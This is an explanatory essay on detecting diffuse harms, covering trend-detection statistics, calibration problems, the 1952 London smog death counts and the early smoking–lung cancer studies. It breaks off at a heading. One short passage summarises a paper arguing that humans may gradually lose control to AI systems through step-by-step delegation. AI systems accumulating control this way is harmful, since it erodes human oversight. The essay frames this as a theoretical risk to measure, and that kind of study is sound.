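# How new measurements revealed diffuse harms, and what would reveal a gradual loss of human control over AI

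## Diffuse harms and what a measurement needs to show them

When a factory explodes, everyone can see who died and what killed them. If something raises each person's yearly risk of dying by one in 100,000 in a country of 50 million, another 500 people die each year, but no family or doctor can tell which deaths it caused.

A diffuse harm is spread over so many people, places or years that no single case shows it. Polluted air, tobacco smoke and lead have harmed people in this way. CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, long-lived industrial gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators) thinned the ozone layer for years before anyone noticed. People learned of these harms, or at least of their size, from counts, instruments or long records. Londoners could see and smell the smog of December 1952, but its death toll became clear when that month's deaths were compared with the number expected. Much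 of the evidence on smoking came from researchers who recorded people's habits and then followed those people for years.

A measurement needs four things to show a harm of this kind. The first is a quantity that people can record the same way each time. The second is a baseline, the level of that quantity before the suspected cause began to act. The third is enough precision to distinguish the change from natural variability, the ups and downs that occur without the suspected cause. The fourth is a way to separate the suspected cause from confounders, which are other factors linked to both the suspected cause and the outcome that can make the two look connected. For example, districts with dirty air are often poor, and poverty shortens lives in other ways.

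### The quantity and the baseline

Depending on which quantity scientists measure, a harm can become detectable in 25 years or in a hundred. In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) used current climate models to ask when scientists could first have detected the human influence if they had been able to measure air temperatures accurately from 1860 onwards. Rising carbon dioxide cools the middle and upper stratosphere, far above the weather, and that cooling would have been clear by about 1885. Good measurements over the northern mid-latitudes alone would have delayed detection only to 1894. The warming of the lower atmosphere, where people live, would have become detectable in the second half of the twentieth century, as the researchers explained in Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate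 Change Came Early*.

The gap arises because stratospheric cooling is large and its pattern looks quite unlike the effects of volcanoes, the sun or the climate's own fluctuations. Lower down, the human and natural patterns are more alike. The exact dates depend on how well the models reproduce nineteenth-century variability, which nobody measured at the time. Still, the quantity people care about most may be a poor place to look for the first sign of a problem.

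A baseline may already include the harm, because people tend to start measuring once they are worried. By then the suspected cause may have been acting for decades, and everyone may take the resulting level for normal. The problem is worst when everyone has nearly the same exposure. Comparing sick people with healthy people then reveals differences in susceptibility but misses the common cause, because there is no unexposed group. Investigators have to find a population with a different exposure, or physical evidence from an earlier time.

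### How many years a trend takes to show

Even with a good quantity and a known baseline, a slow change can hide in the noise for a long time. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, gave what has become a standard estimate of how long. For monthly readings with a steady (linear) trend, the number of years needed is approximately

n = [ (3.3 × s / w) × √( (1 + f) / (1 − f) ) ]^(2/3)

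Here w is the trend per year, and s is the standard deviation, or typical size, of the noise that remains in the monthly readings after removing the seasons and the trend. f is the correlation between the noise in successive months. It is zero if one month's noise doesn't help predict the next, and approaches 1 if a high month nearly always follows a high month. A record of n years gives a 90% chance of detecting the trend. The trend counts as detected if its estimate is more than twice its standard error, which is roughly the usual 95% confidence level.

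The formula follows from the standard error of the trend estimate, which is about s / n^(3/2) multiplied by the same square root. This error shrinks quickly as n grows because a longer record contains more readings and gives the trend more time to build up. For the estimate to pass the threshold of two standard errors nine times out of ten, the true trend has to be about 3.3 standard errors. The extra 1.3 or so allows for noise that makes the estimate too low. Setting w equal to 3.3 standard errors and solving for n gives the expression above.

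If s = 1 and w = 0.1, the trend over a year is a tenth the size of a typical monthly fluctuation. With f = 0, the formula gives 33^(2/3), or about 10 years. With f = 0.5, it gives about 15 years. If f = 0 but the trend is half as large, it gives about 16. The formula's constant applies only to monthly data. With one equally noisy reading a year and no correlation between readings, the 10 years become about 24.

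Correlation lengthens the wait because neighbouring readings partly repeat each other. *The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* gives an approximation for this, in which a record's effective length is its actual length times (1 − f) / (1 + f), less a small correction.*The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (2014)

 thus treats ten years of monthly readings with f = 0.5, 120 readings in all, as the equivalent of just under 40 independent ones.

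Weatherhead and her co-workers examined ultraviolet radiation records from 14 American stations and found that a trend of 5% per decade would take 15 to 24 years to detect, depending on the station. A station with less noise can still take longer to reveal the trend expected there. A 5% trend would be detectable sooner in Tallahassee than in Detroit (17 years against 20), but the researchers expected ozone thinning to cause a larger change in Detroit, so the expected trend would be detectable there first (26 years against 33). At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where the expected trend was only 0.6% per decade, they estimated that detection would take 97 years.

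These figures are planning estimates and deserve some caution. The analyst has to estimate f from the data, and a short record gives a poor estimate. For ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan, the formula gives 13.6 years, but if f came from two years of readings, the plausible range would be 9 to 20 years. The formula also assumes that correlation in the noise fades quickly. With f = 0.5, the correlation between readings five months apart is about 3%, but in nature it may last longer. Cohn and Lins (2005) observed that people seldom dispute the size of a trend in river flow or temperature, but that its statistical significance is harder to settle because it depends on assumptions about the underlying process. If a quantity naturally rises and falls over several decades, twenty years of data may cover only the rise, and the formula's estimate will be too optimistic.

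### Calibration and changes of method

A record that runs for decades will usually outlast its instruments. Calibration means checking an instrument against a known standard, so that readings years apart can be compared. Without it, researchers can mistake a change in the instrument for a change in what it measures.

The effect can be large, as in the ultraviolet record from Albuquerque. Between 1978 and 1990 the readings fell by 0.85% a year, about four times the standard error. But the record includes a sudden drop of about 9% in September 1986, the cause of which Weatherhead and colleagues did not know. When they allowed for that drop, the trend became a rise of 0.10% a year, with a standard error of 0.32, which is indistinguishable from no trend.

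Allowing for a jump makes a trend take longer to detect, because the two look alike in noisy data and the analyst has to estimate both from the same readings. A jump halfway through the record adds roughly 50% to the years needed. In one of the paper's examples, with a trend of 1% a year, detection takes 18.9 years instead of 11.9. Running the old and new instruments side by side for a while removes most of this delay, since the overlap gives a separate estimate of the jump.

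Changes in how data are collected can do the same damage as changes of instrument. The reported rate of maternal death in the United States rose from 9.66 per 100,000 live births in 2000 to 23.42 in 2020. Between 2003 and 2017, the states adopted a new death certificate with a checkbox for whether a dead woman had recently been pregnant. They adopted it in different years, so researchers could compare rates just before and just after the change. Rossen, Womack and colleagues (2020) did this in *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends*, a study for the National Center for Health Statistics, which compiles the figures. They found that the checkbox added an average of 9.6 deaths per 100,000 live births to the reported rate, and that after accounting for this, the rate did not change significantly from 1999 to 2017.

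Park, Bilinski and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Trends in Maternal, Fetal and Infant Mortality in the United States, 2000-2023*. They excluded the vaguely specified causes of death that the checkbox had inflated, and the remaining rate stayed between 6.75 and 10.24 until 2020. It then jumped to 18.86 in 2021, during the pandemic, so the corrected series could still show a real rise. It is less certain how much of the earlier increase the checkbox explains. They estimate 66%, with an interval from 14% to 117%, and earlier studies of various groups of states gave estimates from 31% to 90%.

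The old certificates missed many maternal deaths, which is why the checkbox was added. The new ones caught more of these deaths but also introduced errors. A review in Texas found no evidence of recent pregnancy in about half of the deaths it examined that carried an obstetric code. Neither method gives the true level, and joining their figures produces a trend that neither would have shown alone.

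A change of method can also hide a trend. In 1990 ships supplied about 80% of sea surface temperature readings, and by 2015 buoys supplied about 80%. Readings from ships were about 0.12°C warmer than those from buoys, so the shift to buoys lowered the average reading and hid part of the warming. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration corrected its record for this and made other changes, which together raised the warming trend for 1997 to 2015 from 0.07°C to 0.12°C per decade.

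A correction that nearly doubles a trend is open to doubt. Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing recent warming using instrumentally homogeneous sea surface temperature records*, tested it by building separate records from one type of instrument at a time: buoys, satellites and drifting Argo floats. The corrected record agreed with the buoy and satellite records, while the old one was too cool. The agreement with satellites is stronger evidence, because the corrected record already used buoy data but no satellite data. Two of the three Argo records favoured the correction, while the third could not be used to distinguish the old version from the new.

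Older sea temperatures are harder to correct because no such independent instruments existed. *A Dynamically Consistent ENsemble of Temperature at the Earth surface since 1850* explains that sailors hauled up water in buckets, where it cooled by evaporation, and that later crews measured it at the engine intake, where the ship's heat warmed it. Corrections to these records do not always increase the estimated warming. *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations* compares reconstructions from ocean and land data and finds that the ocean-based one is about 0.26°C too cold for 1900 to 1930. Correcting this reduces the estimated warming of the early twentieth century but leaves the total since the mid-nineteenth century unchanged.

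### Separating the cause from everything else

A well-calibrated record can show that a trend is real without showing what caused it. One common check on the cause is to look for a dose-response pattern, in which more exposure goes with more of the outcome. If a pollutant does the damage, towns with more of it should suffer more, other things being equal. But towns often differ in other ways. If the most polluted towns are also the poorest, poverty can produce the same pattern, and the investigator has to compare towns of similar wealth or find a place where pollution and poverty don't go together.

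Another check is to look for the effect where the suspected cause cannot have acted. Rossen and colleagues worried that states might have introduced electronic death registration, or some other improvement, along with the checkbox. So they designed a test using deaths from causes such as injury and overdose among girls under 10 and women aged 55 to 59, whose assigned cause of death does not depend on the checkbox. A shift in those figures when a state adopted the checkbox would point to a confounder. The climate researchers reasoned similarly when they used patterns, since a volcano or a brighter sun would not affect the stratosphere in the same way as carbon dioxide.

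### A possible diffuse harm from AI

A gradual loss of human control over AI is a harm that may still lie mostly ahead. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people may hand over work and decisions to AI systems step by step, with good local reasons each time, until humans can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. No single step would look like a loss of control, and no AI system would need to seize power or even malfunction. The argument is theoretical, and the paper proposes things to measure but does not establish how far the process has gone. It also acknowledges that many of the systems in question, such as economies and states, have no external reference point for judging how well they serve human interests.

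## The London smog of 1952 and the counting of excess deaths

Early on Friday 5 December 1952, a dense fog settled over London. High pressure and cold, still air trapped the fog and the smoke from the city's coal fires until the following Tuesday morning. Statisticians later estimated that the smog killed about 4,000 people. While it lasted, hardly anyone knew that so many people were dying.

### Why people did not notice

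*The Big Smoke* (Berridge and Taylor, 2005) contains recollections from people who lived through the smog. One of them, Roy Parker, was a student in south-east London. His father, a locomotive driver with damaged lungs, spent that weekend gasping for breath, but Parker did not connect this with any wider disaster. Fogs were familiar, the men in his family all had bad chests, and there were no bodies in the street. The newspapers reported on stalled transport, cancelled matches, street crime and the prize cattle that fell ill at the Smithfield agricultural show.

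Donald Acheson, a doctor at the Middlesex Hospital, saw patients struggling to breathe spill over into every ward, including the obstetric ones. When the mortuary ran out of space, the staff had to use the anatomy department's dissecting room. But he could see only one hospital. Greater London had about 8.5 million people, so 4,000 extra deaths meant about one for every 2,100 people. A family doctor with 2,500 patients would have lost, on average, about one more than usual.

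Logan, in *Mortality in the London Fog Incident, 1952*, also found that the mix of ages among the dead was much like that of an ordinary winter. Deaths had risen at all ages, most of all above 45.

### The register of deaths

Logan was the chief medical statistician at the General Register Office, which had collected records of deaths in England and Wales since civil registration began in 1837. From 1875, families faced a fine if they failed to report a death. William Farr was the office's first "compiler of abstracts", in effect its chief statistician, and stayed until he retired in 1880, as Halliday recounts. *Constructing vital statistics* describes how Farr built on suggestions by another statistician, Thomas Rowe Edmonds, for using death rates to assess the health of whole communities.

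A total means little without something to compare it with. The office compared deaths in towns with deaths in the country, for example. A review of the *Third Annual Report of the Registrar-General of Births, Deaths, and Marriages* remarked on the "excess" of deaths in childbirth in the towns, where 1,560 mothers had died, compared with 909 in the country, from nearly the same number of deliveries.

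The other comparison was with the same weeks of earlier years. By 1841 the office was producing weekly tables for London, and by the 1860s journalists were using them. *The Effect of the Frost upon Public Health*, a note from 1861, reported over 700 more deaths in a fortnight than the average for the previous ten years. It attributed them mainly to the cold, although a dense fog had covered the city on one of the worst days.

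During a fog in December 1873, the death rate across London rose 40% above normal, according to the Met Office's *The Great Smog of 1952*, and Logan had attributed some 300 deaths to a fog in 1948. Because registrars routinely recorded every death, the evidence existed whether or not anyone had suspected the smog in advance. Researchers soon used the same registration system to track deaths among smokers.

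The returns took time, however. On 16 December, a week after the fog had cleared, a member of parliament asked the health minister, Iain Macleod, how many people it had killed. According to Hansard (1952), the parliamentary record, he had a total only for the week ending 6 December, when there were 2,062 deaths from all causes, against 1,543 in the same week of 1951. Three days later, the Ministry of Health's *Smoke-Laden Fog* (1952), a statement for the medical press, gave the total for the following, more important week as 4,703. Logan's estimate of 4,000 came about ten weeks after the smog.

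### Calculating the excess

Excess deaths are the deaths in a period minus an expected number, which someone has to choose based on comparable periods.

Greater London registered 2,062 deaths in the week ending 6 December, 4,703 in the week ending 13 December, 3,138 in the week ending 20 December and 2,234 in the week ending 27 December. Logan counted the excess in the two middle weeks, when 7,841 people died. If the week ending 6 December was normal, 4,124 people would have died in those two weeks anyway, and the excess is 3,717. If the average for the same weeks of the previous five years is a better guide, about 3,770 would have died anyway, and the excess is 4,075.

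The first figure is lower because deaths were already rising before the fog. In the County of London, the inner part of the city, weekly registered deaths had risen from 693 in early November to 945 by 6 December, according to the London County Council's medical officer. Logan settled on 4,000 because the likely errors could have made the count too high or too low. Some of the excess deaths might have had another cause, while some fog deaths might have been registered after 20 December, especially given delays over the Christmas holidays.

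The timing pointed strongly to the fog. Using dates of death instead of registration, Logan found that deaths rose clearly on the first day, peaked on 7 and 8 December, and were still almost twice their pre-fog level on 15 December. Pollution peaked on the same two days. At County Hall in central London, the London County Council recorded 0.30 milligrams of smoke per cubic metre and 0.09 parts per million (ppm) of sulphur dioxide, a gas that burning coal gives off, on 1 December. On 7 and 8 December the readings reached 4.46 milligrams and 1.34 ppm, about fifteen times as high. Deaths stayed high after the air had cleared, as one would expect if some people fell ill in the fog and died days later.

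The causes of death were also consistent with harm from smoke. In the County of London, weekly deaths rose from 76 to 704 for bronchitis and from 118 to 281 for coronary disease. Suicides did not increase, and there is no obvious reason smoke would cause them. Deaths from motor accidents did not increase either, but this is weaker evidence because fewer vehicles were on the roads.

### Cold as a confounder

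Cold weather also kills. *The Excess Winter Deaths Measure* reports that in London between 1997 and 2012, deaths were 19% higher from December to March than in the rest of the year, but only 7% higher after researchers removed the deaths linked to temperature. In a report for 1958, in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse* collection, a medical officer pointed out that every London smog known to have caused excess deaths had coincided with low temperatures. The officer thought it impossible to say how many deaths were due to the fog of November 1958 and how many to the cold.

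Cold alone cannot explain why deaths rose so much more in London than elsewhere in December 1952. Eight towns in the south-east, among them Brighton, Hastings and Maidstone, had weather much like London's but far less smoke. According to London County Council figures, their combined deaths rose by 19%, from 194 in the week ending 6 December to 230 in the next, while Greater London's rose by 128%. Logan made a similar comparison with the other large towns of England and Wales, which had 14 million people. Their deaths rose by 164 in the same week, against 2,641 in Greater London.

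An estimate from a single smog depends on one set of weeks. In *London Fog*, Hanlon (2018) compared weekly deaths from 1866 to 1965 with the dates of the city's fogs, and attributed at least one in every 200 London deaths over that century to the fogs.

### Influenza and the months that followed

Deaths in London stayed high for the rest of the winter. The Ministry of Health's 1954 report on the smog counted no fog deaths after 20 December. It attributed the later excess deaths to influenza but acknowledged that pollution might have caused some of them. The government had been reluctant to act on smoke, and Harold Macmillan, the minister responsible for air pollution, had resisted an inquiry until May 1953. The influenza explanation was convenient for the government, though it could still have been correct.

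Michelle Bell and Devra Davis (2001) rejected the cut-off. They compared the whole period with the previous winter and put the toll at about 12,000. Logan had already counted roughly 4,000 of these deaths. The rest occurred between 21 December and 28 February, when 8,275 more people died than a year earlier.

Different choices of expected deaths and end date give very different totals for Greater London:

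| Expected deaths based on | Deaths counted until | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Week ending 6 December 1952 | 13 December | 2,641 |
| Week ending 6 December 1952 | 20 December | 3,717 |
| Week ending 6 December 1952 | 27 December | 3,889 |
| Same weeks of the previous five years | 20 December | 4,075 |
| One week of December 1951 (1,543 deaths) | 20 December | 4,755 |
| Previous winter | 28 February | about 12,000 |
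| Previous winter | 31 March | over 13,500 |

If the expected number of deaths is too low by 100 a week, the excess over ten weeks will be too high by 1,000. The winter of 1951–52 had neither an influenza epidemic nor an extreme smog, so it was a low baseline. A longer average would include the severe influenza epidemic of 1951, which would raise the baseline. In a report held by the Wellcome Library, a medical officer writing about a later smog considered a satisfactory seasonal average impossible because fogs, cold spells and epidemics shift from year to year. Two methods nevertheless gave similar estimates of the death toll from that smog, 480 and 440.

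Influenza cannot explain the deaths of early December 1952. The County Council's medical officer saw no sign of a true epidemic then, and laboratories isolated the virus in south-east England only in the last week of the month. Influenza spread through London in January and February. In one general practice of about 6,000 people, 6% of patients caught it that winter, and the doctor's records over twenty years suggested that about 0.2% of influenza patients died. A vaccine trial found a similar attack rate, 6.6%, among unvaccinated volunteers in the group of areas that included London. At the practice's rates, influenza would have killed about 1,030 of London's 8.6 million people. For it to have killed 8,275 at the same fatality rate, nearly half of London would have had to catch it.

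The 0.2% is a weak basis for the case against influenza. The practice had about 360 influenza patients that winter, and at a death rate of 0.2% fewer than one of them would have died. Doctors also attribute most of the deaths that influenza brings on to some other illness. *From respiratory diseases to nervous system disorders* (Walkowiak and Walkowiak, 2023) applied the excess-deaths method to this problem in Poland. It separated the normal seasonal pattern of deaths from the peaks above it, and estimated that 142,000 deaths between 2000 and 2019 were associated with influenza. Official records gave influenza as the cause of only 0.61% of them.

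Excess deaths in other epidemics are a better comparison. *1951 Influenza Epidemic, England and Wales, Canada, and the United States* puts excess deaths from all causes in England and Wales at 178 per 100,000 people in 1951 and 123 per 100,000 in the pandemic of 1957–58. The 8,275 deaths in London come to 96 per 100,000, so an epidemic a little over half as deadly as that of 1951 could have caused them all.

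There is evidence on the other side. Contemporary reports described the 1953 epidemic as mild, and air pollution stayed above normal through January. Bell and Davis found that weekly deaths rose and fell with pollution, after allowing for temperature, even when they left out the week of the smog. But that finding concerns pollution over the whole winter, and does not show that the five-day smog in December was still causing deaths in February. Logan had also noticed that when London's deaths rose again around New Year, they rose in the other large towns too, where the smog could not have caused them.

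The estimate of 4,000 is therefore much better supported. The 12,000 is better understood as the total number by which deaths that winter exceeded deaths the winter before, and smoke caused an unknown share of that excess.

### Effects decades later

Some of the harm may have taken decades to appear. *Effect of In utero Exposure to Air Pollution on Adulthood Hospitalizations* (Martin-Bassols, de New and colleagues, 2023) used English hospital records from 1997 to 2020 to study 36,281 people born between December 1952 and July 1956. Among those born in London, 12% of people who had been in the womb during the smog were later admitted to hospital for a respiratory condition, compared with 9% of those conceived afterwards. Outside London the figure was 11% for both groups, so the slight age difference between the groups does not explain the gap in London.

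After adjustments, smog exposure was associated with an estimated increase of 2.58 percentage points in the chance of a hospital stay, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 4.30. If the effect is causal, the smog put about 28 of the study's 1,071 exposed Londoners in hospital who would otherwise have avoided it.

For people exposed as infants, the evidence is mixed. In a larger sample that included children up to two years old at the time of the smog, Martin-Bassols and colleagues found no identifiable effect of exposure after birth on hospital stays after age 40. In another English study, of 2,916 people, exposure in the first year of life was associated with a rise of about 20 percentage points in childhood asthma. Both findings could be right, since they concern different outcomes, but such a large effect in a fairly small sample calls for caution.

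### What the count cannot tell

A count of excess deaths does not show how much longer the dead would have lived. If the smog had killed only people who would have died within a week or two anyway, death registrations should have dropped below normal soon afterwards. They had not by 27 December, though the approach of influenza could have hidden a drop.

An excess-death count cannot identify individual victims. Road accidents killed 189 people in the County of London in 1952, and officials could have listed every one. They could not have made such a list for the smog, although deaths in the county rose by 1,539 in the week ending 13 December alone, according to a local health report in the Wellcome Library. Bronchitis killed 704 people there that week. Based on the week before, about 76 of them, or roughly one in nine, would have been expected to die of it anyway, but nothing on their death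 certificates distinguishes them from the rest.

Local health officials tried to judge individual cases. The National Archives' *The Great Smog of 1952* (2022) quotes a report on a 33-year-old woman from St Pancras with a history of chest trouble, who died on 9 December, a few hours after reaching hospital. The report concluded that the fog seemed to have hastened her death. It probably had, but nobody could know how long she would have lived in clean air.

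## Smoking and lung cancer: following people from habit to death

Registrars in England and Wales recorded 612 deaths from lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. The population had grown and aged, but not nearly enough to explain a fifteenfold rise. Death records showed the increase, but not whether the people who died had smoked. To connect smoking with the disease, researchers had to question patients who had lung cancer, and later question healthy people and follow them until they died.

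### Why the harm stayed hidden

Some specialists thought that recorded lung cancer deaths had risen mainly because doctors had become better at recognising the disease. The statistician Percy Stocks replied that recorded deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities. The physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill reviewed the dispute in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950) and concluded that better diagnosis could explain only part of the rise.

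Tobacco was one of several suspected causes of lung cancer, along with coal smoke, exhaust fumes and dust from tarred roads. According to Thun, in *When truth is unwelcome*, Doll and Hill were both smokers and at first expected roads and cars to matter more than tobacco.

Smoking was hard to suspect as a cause of lung cancer because so many men smoked. In the London hospitals that Doll and Hill studied, 96% of the men without cancer had been smokers, so a surgeon who noticed that nearly all his lung cancer patients smoked could have found the same among his hernia patients.

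Most smokers also escaped the disease. Doll, Peto and colleagues later measured lung cancer death rates among men who kept smoking cigarettes (*Mortality in relation to smoking*, 2004). Their figures imply that about 16% of such men would die of lung cancer between the ages of 45 and 85 if nothing else killed them first. The actual share would be lower, because many would die of something else. At the 1947 rate, a family doctor with 2,500 patients would have lost about one to lung cancer every two years.

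The disease also came decades after the habit. British adults smoked an average of one cigarette a day in 1905, four in 1933 and six in 1941. Across eleven countries, men's lung cancer death rates in 1950 tended to be higher where cigarette consumption had been higher in 1930, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

This delay produced a misleading age pattern. In 1945 lung cancer death rates among men in England and Wales peaked at ages 55 to 64 and were lower among older men, whereas rates for other cancers kept rising with age. A Dutch researcher named Korteweg regrouped the deaths by year of birth, and the pattern disappeared. The oldest men had lower rates because they belonged to generations with less exposure to the cause. He predicted that rates in old age would keep rising, and over the next 30 years they did. He believed the cause was mainly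 cigarettes but wrote only of "irritating factors". Doll (2001) recalled in *Cohort studies* that Korteweg's views on tobacco had aroused too much hostility in the Netherlands for him to be more explicit.

### The case-control studies of 1950

A case-control study compares the past exposure of people with a disease to that of people without it. Five such studies of smoking and lung cancer appeared in 1950. Ernest Wynder began the largest American one as a medical student, after seeing the autopsy of a man with lung cancer whose widow said he had smoked two packs a day. Evarts Graham, a distinguished chest surgeon and heavy smoker, was sceptical but let Wynder interview patients on his wards.

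Wynder and Graham reported on 605 men with lung cancer, excluding a small group with adenocarcinoma, for which they found no link to smoking. Only 1.3% of the 605 were non-smokers, and 51.2% had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day for the past 20 years. They estimated that among other hospital patients of the same ages, 14.6% were non-smokers and 19.1% smoked that heavily.

Twenty London hospitals notified Doll and Hill of patients with cancer of the lung, stomach or bowel. Four almoners (hospital social workers) interviewed the patients using a set questionnaire. For each lung cancer patient, the almoner also interviewed a control patient who didn't have cancer, was of the same sex and five-year age group, and was usually in the same hospital at about the same time. Doll and Hill defined a smoker as anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. After checking the diagnoses,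 they had 709 lung cancer patients (649 men and 60 women) and 709 controls.

Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 male controls. Among the women, the numbers were 19 of 60 and 32 of 60. Among male smokers, 26.0% of the lung cancer patients had smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the controls.

Two men against 27 may look like a small difference in groups of 649, but it implies a large relative risk, which is the rate of a disease among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. A case-control study cannot measure either rate, because the researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to interview. It can still estimate the ratio between them. Among the patients with the disease, the ratio of smokers to non-smokers equals the same ratio in the population multiplied by the relative risk. The controls give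 an estimate of the population's ratio, so dividing by it leaves the relative risk:

(647 / 2) ÷ (622 / 27) = 323.5 ÷ 23.0 = 14

Researchers did not yet use this method in 1950. Thun gives the same figure of 14 for the British study and considers it too high to dismiss as bias. That estimate is imprecise because it depends on two non-smokers; with four, it would have been 7. For the American study he gives nearly 7, although the percentages above would give about 13.

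### Faulty memories and unsuitable controls

Patients with lung cancer might have exaggerated their smoking because they blamed it for their illness. Doll and Hill reasoned that, if so, patients with other chest complaints would have exaggerated too. But those patients reported smoking about as much as patients with illnesses elsewhere in the body.

The interviewers could also have introduced bias, since they nearly always knew which cancer a patient was supposed to have. Doll and Hill could test for this because the interviewers had questioned 209 patients who were wrongly thought to have lung cancer. If the interviewers had been inflating the answers, these patients would have looked like heavy smokers too. But only 8% of them smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 25% of the patients who really had lung cancer, and the two groups still differed sharply after Doll and Hill allowed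 for age and sex.

The choice of controls was harder to check. If hospital patients smoked less than other people, lung cancer patients would look like heavy smokers by comparison. Doll and Hill found similar smoking habits among patients with five different kinds of illness, and thought it unlikely that all five groups smoked unusually little. But they could not tell from this comparison whether all five smoked more than usual. Later studies linked smoking to heart disease, bronchitis and ulcers, so the controls may well have smoked more than the general public, in which case the study understated the risk.

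Smokers with lung cancer were slightly less likely than other smokers to say they inhaled (61.6% against 67.2%), an anomaly that Doll and Hill reported but could not explain. In the later study of women doctors, deep inhalation was more common among those who developed lung cancer, according to *The British Doctors’ Study (1951–2001)*.

They also raised the possibility that some common cause led people both to smoke and to develop cancer. They dismissed it because they could not think of anything that would produce the habit and then, 20 to 50 years later, the disease.

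Few scientists accepted the conclusion. *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, noted a shortage of convincing experimental evidence. Wynder, Graham and a colleague supplied some in 1953 by painting tar from cigarette smoke on the skin of mice for an average of 71 weeks, which produced tumours in about half of them. But mouse skin is very different from the human lung, and Hill wanted to test the prediction on people.

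### The British Doctors Study

A cohort study records people's exposure, then follows them to see who falls ill or dies. Because people report their habits before they fall ill, the illness cannot distort their answers. Hill, later known for his 1965 list of nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal, suggested following doctors. He expected them to take an interest and describe their habits accurately. They would also be easy to trace, because they had to stay on the Medical Register to practise.

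At the end of October 1951, Doll and Hill wrote to nearly 60,000 doctors. The questionnaire covered one side of a sheet of paper and asked at most seven questions. About 40,000 doctors replied, and 34,439 of the usable replies came from men. Doll and Hill sent no reminders, and with little help, they took a year to open the letters and put the answers on punch cards.

Doctors who replied smoked somewhat less than those who did not, as Doll, Peto and colleagues noted in an earlier paper, *Mortality in relation to smoking* (1994). This made the sample a poor guide to how much doctors in general smoked. But the study compared smokers with non-smokers within the sample, and a low reply rate among smokers would not by itself make the smokers who replied die sooner.

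The researchers first learned of deaths from the Registrar General's staff, who sent them copies of death certificates that gave the person's occupation as doctor. By 1956 they knew that some certificates omitted the occupation, so they added records from the General Medical Council and the British Medical Association. Later they also wrote to the doctors in the study. When a certificate mentioned lung cancer, they asked the doctor who had signed it for the evidence. In the first ten years they rejected only 10 of 222 such diagnoses, relying on the judgement of a chest physician who did not know the men's smoking habits. After twenty years they had lost track of just 101 men, and another 102 had asked to leave the study.

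The first report, in 1954, covered less than three years and included only 36 lung cancer deaths, while the hospital study had reached 709 patients in about 18 months. Doll and Hill had begun with that case-control study because cohort studies of uncommon diseases need many people and many years. Though few, the 36 deaths matched the earlier prediction that the risk would rise with the amount smoked.

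By the 1956 report, 1,714 of the men aged 35 and over had died, 84 of them from lung cancer. The yearly death rates, adjusted for age, were as follows:

| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men per year | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 7 | 1 |
| Light smokers | 47 | 7 |
| Moderate smokers | 86 | 12 |
| Heavy smokers (over 25 cigarettes a day) | 166 | 24 |

The study had so few non-smokers that their death rate can rest on only one or two deaths, so the risks relative to non-smokers are imprecise. But the dose-response pattern among smokers does not depend on that rate, and heavy smokers died of lung cancer about 3.5 times as often as light smokers. The researchers also found that smokers died at higher rates than non-smokers from coronary thrombosis, chronic bronchitis, peptic ulcer and tuberculosis of the lungs.

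### The American Cancer Society cohort

Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn began a similar but much larger study for the American Cancer Society a few months after the British one. Hammond told Doll that its purpose was to disprove that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Volunteers for the society recruited nearly 190,000 men aged 50 to 69 from among their friends, and later reported which of the men had died. The men were not a random sample of American men, but the study again compared smokers with non-smokers within the same group.

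After an average of 44 months, nearly 12,000 men had died. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at 10.4 times the rate of non-smokers. Hammond and Horn checked the cancer diagnoses with doctors, hospitals and tumour registries. They obtained information on 2,242 of the 2,350 tumours named on death certificates, and found that only six of those diagnoses were wrong.

Cigarette smokers' overall death rate was 57% higher than that of non-smokers. Heart disease accounted for over half of the extra deaths, even though smokers died of it at only 1.7 times the non-smokers' rate. Heart disease is such a common cause of death that even a modest relative risk adds many deaths. Suppose that in a group of non-smokers 100 men die of heart disease and 5 of lung cancer. In a similar group of smokers, smokers' higher death rates would add 70 deaths from heart disease and 47 from lung cancer.

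Lung cancer drew attention to smoking because it was so rare among non-smokers. Smoking did more harm through heart disease, but that harm was much harder to see among the many heart deaths that would have occurred anyway.

### Fifty years of deaths

Doll and his co-workers followed the British doctors until 2001, by which time 25,346 of the men were known to have died. Among those born between 1900 and 1930, men who kept smoking cigarettes died on average about ten years younger than men who had never smoked. The loss varied among the smokers, because smoking killed about half of them, and those men lost more than ten years on average.

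The early results had greatly understated this harm. Among men aged 70 to 89, cigarette smokers died at 1.16 times the rate of non-smokers in the 1950s and 2.83 times the rate in the 1990s. The old men of the 1950s had grown up before cigarettes became common, while those of the 1990s had usually smoked them since youth. Death rates among elderly non-smokers had also halved between those decades, but smokers had gained almost nothing from the same medical progress. Doll and colleagues acknowledged in their 1994 report that even the twenty-year estimates were much too low.

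Longer follow-up also made the lung cancer figures more reliable. Eighteen lifelong non-smokers died of it between the ages of 35 and 84, close to the 19.5 expected from non-smokers' death rates in a much larger American study. At those rates, 13.7 of the continuing cigarette smokers would have died of lung cancer, but 218 did, about 16 times as many.

Researchers now use lung cancer to estimate how much harm smoking does in whole populations. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* explains that non-smokers in most rich countries have similarly low lung cancer rates, so deaths above that level indicate how heavily a population has smoked. Researchers use this excess to estimate smoking's share of deaths from heart disease and other causes. The method is crude and works only where death certificates are reliable and non-smokers' rates are low.

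### Fisher's gene and Cornfield's reply

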